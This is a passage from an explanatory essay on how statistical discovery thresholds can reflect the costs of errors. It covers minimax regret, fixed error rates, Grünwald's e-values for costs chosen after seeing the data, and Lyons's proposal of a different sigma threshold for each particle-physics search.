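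Economists who study treatment choice use a related method called minimax regret, which picks the decision rule with the smallest maximum regret. A rule's regret is the probability that it makes the wrong choice, multiplied by how much worse that choice is than the right one. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) argues for minimax regret on the grounds that a small maximum regret means a nearly optimal choice whatever the truth is. In the physicist's cost matrix correct decisions cost nothing, so minimax and minimax regret give the same threshold. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) extends minimax regret to researchers who can pay for follow-up data, and derives a lower and an upper threshold for them.

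Minimax can work poorly when the signal strength is unknown. Suppose missing a particle costs B however weak its signal is. The worst case is a particle whose signal is too weak to affect the data, which the physicist will miss with probability 1 − alpha. Setting the expected cost of a false discovery, A × alpha, equal to B × (1 − alpha) gives an alpha of B/(A + B), or about 1% for a cost ratio of 100. The threshold is 2.33 sigma and stays there however much data she collects. To avoid this, she has to say how weak a signal she would not mind missing, or let the cost of a miss shrink with the signal. The second option is natural in medicine, where overlooking a tiny benefit does little harm.

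### Fixing the error rates

Most sciences avoid the argument about costs by fixing alpha. If one physicist gives a particle a 50% chance of existing and another gives it 0.1%, both can still sign a paper that reports five sigma, and anyone with the data and the background model can check the number. This helps considerably in a collaboration of thousands.

The disadvantage is that fixed error rates can hide strange priorities. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) gives the example of patients who live one year on average with the usual treatment and would live either a third of a year or five years with a new one. With the conventional alpha of 5% and beta of 20%, the expected loss, or regret, is 0.05 × 2/3, or a thirtieth of a year, if the new treatment is worse, and 0.20 × 4, or four fifths of a year, if it is better. Swapping the two error rates would reduce the larger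 regret to a fifth of a year. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that the theory of hypothesis testing gives no reason for the conventional rates.

We can also ask how heavily we would have to weight one kind of error against the other to justify a given alpha. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) does this for a government deciding whether to adopt a new policy, using a weighted version of minimax regret. A one-sided test at the 5% level is the best rule for a government that weights the regret from adopting a bad policy about 102 times as heavily as the regret from missing a good one. At the 1% level, the weight is about 970. These weights are so high partly because adopting a policy with no effect causes no regret in this model. A false discovery in physics does harm even though the true effect is zero, so these weights do not apply to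 a particle search.

The same problem affects attempts to improve on the convention. The proposal to lower alpha from 0.05 to 0.005 for new findings relied partly on replication studies in psychology and experimental economics, in which results below 0.005 replicated about twice as often as those between 0.005 and 0.05. Machete objects that its proponents did not work out how many more real effects researchers would miss. For a study with 80% power at the two-sided 5% level, the stricter level would raise the chance of a miss from 20% to 50%. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on A, B and the prior, which the fixed level was supposed to make unnecessary. Golchi and Lockhart's calibrated Higgs search had the same difficulty, since one error rate implied very different cost ratios for people with different priors.

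### E-values and costs chosen late

Sometimes nobody knows the costs until the result is known. Grünwald (2022), in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, imagines a company that finds a 15-year-old report on a medicine. The researchers had set alpha at 5% and obtained a p-value below 1%. Making the medicine was too expensive then, but it is now cheap enough that the company would go ahead if alpha had been 1%. The company can't act as if alpha had been 1%, because an error rate chosen after seeing the p-value no longer describes how often the procedure goes wrong.

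Grünwald proposes reporting an e-value instead. An e-value is a non-negative number calculated from the data by a formula chosen in advance. Its average over repeated experiments must be at most 1 if H0 is true, so a large e-value is evidence against H0. The likelihood ratio is the simplest example. In Barlow's beam, a pion gives no signal 5% of the time, and the likelihood ratio in favour of a kaon is then 19. The other 95% of the time it gives a signal, and the ratio is 0.05/0.95. The average for pions is 0.05 × 19 + 0.95 × 0.05/0.95 = 1.

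To use an e-value, the physicist first sets a limit on her expected cost when H0 is true. Grünwald suggests the cost of doing nothing when one should have acted, which in her case is B. She then claims a discovery only if

A ≤ e-value × B

If H0 is true, her cost is either zero or A, so it never exceeds the e-value times B. Since the e-value averages at most 1, her expected cost is at most B. This limit holds no matter when or how anyone chose A. For example, her laboratory could look at the data, realise that a government will rely on the claim, and raise A from 100 to 1,000. At x = 4 the e-value is 1,800, so she could still claim a discovery.

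The same rule fails with p-values. In another of Grünwald's examples, officials can vaccinate people over 60, people over 40 or everybody. If the vaccine does not work, these actions cost 20, 100 and 500 times the limit. Suppose the officials take the most drastic action for which the p-value times the cost is within the limit. They will vaccinate people over 60 if the p-value is between 1% and 5%, people over 40 if it is between 0.2% and 1%, and everybody if it is below 0.2%. If the vaccine does not work, the expected cost is 0.04 × 20 + 0.008 × 100 + 0.002 × 500 = 2.6 times the limit, and with more actions to choose from it could grow indefinitely.

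This flexibility reduces the power of the test. If the physicist knew beforehand that her cost ratio was 100, an ordinary test with an alpha of 1% would keep her expected cost under H0 within B. She would claim a discovery above 2.33 sigma and miss 0.4% of real particles. If she uses the likelihood ratio as an e-value instead, she needs 3.42 sigma and will miss 5.7%. To guarantee the five-sigma error rate with this e-value, she would need 5.51 sigma and would miss 70% of real particles, compared with half for the ordinary test. Grünwald finds that a 95% confidence interval based on e-values is at best about 1.4 times as wide as the usual one, so matching the usual width takes about twice as much data. She could recover the lost power with an e-value designed for a cost ratio of 100, but she could never use it to claim a discovery at a higher ratio.

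The method also doesn't settle disagreements about the prior. With a limit of B, the physicist claims a discovery when the likelihood ratio reaches A/B, which is the Bayes rule for a prior that gives the particle an even chance of existing. If she thinks the chance is 1%, a result at 3.42 sigma raises it only to about 50%. A limit of B/99 would restore the Bayes threshold of 4.34 sigma, but her prior would then be hidden in the limit, which she must set before seeing the data.

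Chugg, Lardy and colleagues (2025) strengthen the theory in *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing*, which studies the choice between claiming and not claiming when the costs may depend on the data. They prove that every test that can't be improved upon is based on an e-value. They also note that Bayesians can handle costs that are settled late with no extra effort, by using whatever A and B apply when they decide, but that a Bayesian guarantee is only as reliable as the prior.

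Koning (2026), in *Axioms for validity*, asks whether the guarantee is the right one. Suppose a researcher reports "rejected at 1%" when the p-value is below 1% and "rejected at 5%" when it is between 1% and 5%. Under H0, these reports occur 1% and 4% of the time. Dividing each frequency by the reported level and adding the results gives 0.01/0.01 + 0.04/0.05 = 1.8. The e-value approach requires this sum to be at most 1. Koning calls earlier arguments for the requirement heuristic and derives it from three axioms: validity should depend only on how often each report occurs; it should agree with the ordinary definition when the level is fixed; and picking at random among valid tests should give a valid test, while picking at random among invalid ones should not. The question had been open because some researchers instead require that the chance of a false rejection be no more than the average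 level reported. *Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference* (2026) credits Koning with an earlier proof that any p-value safe to use when the level is chosen late is the inverse of an e-value.

Particle physicists have rarely used e-values. Grosso and colleagues see no strong reason to use them for a standard analysis of a fixed data set, where p-values are more powerful. They also describe two unsolved problems. One is how to build a powerful e-value for a search with no particular signal in mind. The other is that systematic errors turn H0 into a range of hypotheses, so a likelihood ratio calculated against one of them may not be an e-value for the others.

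### A different threshold for each search

Lyons has proposed that physicists keep using sigmas but stop requiring five of them for everything. His 2013 table rates each search by how surprising a discovery would be, its impact, the look-elsewhere effect and the systematic errors, then suggests a threshold. The last column gives the thresholds from Dorigo's modified version:

| Search | Surprise | Impact | Look-elsewhere effect | Systematic errors | Lyons | Dorigo |
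|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single top quarks | No | Low | No | No | 3 | 3 |
| Muon magnetism anomaly | Yes | High | No | Yes | 4 | 5 |
| Higgs boson | Medium | Very high | Mass | Medium | 5 | 5 |
| Dark energy | Yes | Very high | Strength | Yes | 5 | 6 |
| Pentaquark | Yes | High to very high | Mass, decay mode | Medium | 7 | 7 |
| Gravitational waves | No | High | Enormous | Yes | 7 | 7 |
| Neutrinos faster than light | Enormous | Enormous | No | Yes | Over 8 | No number |

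Lyons meant the numbers to provoke discussion and gave no formula for them. Of the four factors, only impact concerns costs. The steps between thresholds also imply large changes in the costs or prior odds. In the normal example, the best threshold rises from five to seven sigma only if the cost ratio times the prior odds against discovery becomes 22,000 times larger.

The thresholds in Lyons's table would have excluded OPERA's six-sigma neutrino result and the H1 collaboration's 6.2-sigma pentaquark, but he wrote the table after physicists had rejected both, so later results are a fairer test. LIGO's first gravitational wave, reported at more than 5.1 sigma, did not clearly reach Lyons's threshold of seven. He intended the thresholds to apply after some correction for the look-elsewhere effect, so an "enormous" effect may count against a search twice, in the correction and in the threshold.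 By 2023 the muon's measured magnetism differed from the prediction by about four sigma, Lyons's threshold for a discovery. Yet Lyons wrote that year that it would be hard to tell whether the theory, the experiment or a new particle was responsible, and that a recent calculation had brought the prediction closer to the measurement.

Lyons, with Grosso and colleagues, has since proposed a simpler scheme. They would require five sigma for new physics, after correcting for the range covered by the analysis, and 3.5 sigma for confirming something the Standard Model predicts. A search for anomalies of any kind could flag a result at three sigma, but physicists would then have to test it on fresh data at the full discovery standard. Grosso and colleagues explain that the three-sigma level carries little risk because physicists would not be claiming a discovery when they flag a result. The level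 only determines how many false leads they follow up and how many real signals they overlook. This scheme is easier to apply than the table because it has only three categories, but it sets the same threshold for a mildly surprising particle and a violation of relativity.

No table can cover every search, and in 2023 Lyons suggested that a group of respected physicists, such as the directors of large laboratories, might have to decide whether a result counts as a discovery or needs further checks. A panel could consider everything that a significance in sigma leaves out, including the costs, without agreeing on a number for each. But its members would still need to agree on a decision, and in 2000 three senior committees at CERN could not agree on whether to keep LEP running. Laboratory directors would also be judging experiments at their own laboratories or at rival ones.

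Dorigo would rather have physicists seek a consensus on the threshold for each important search. If they agreed on it before the data arrived, nobody could adjust it to suit the result. A panel that chose the threshold afterwards could insist on five sigma for results it distrusted but accept four for those it liked. The chance of a false discovery in a search with no particle to find could then be as high as 1 in 32,000, about 100 times the chance under a fixed five-sigma threshold.
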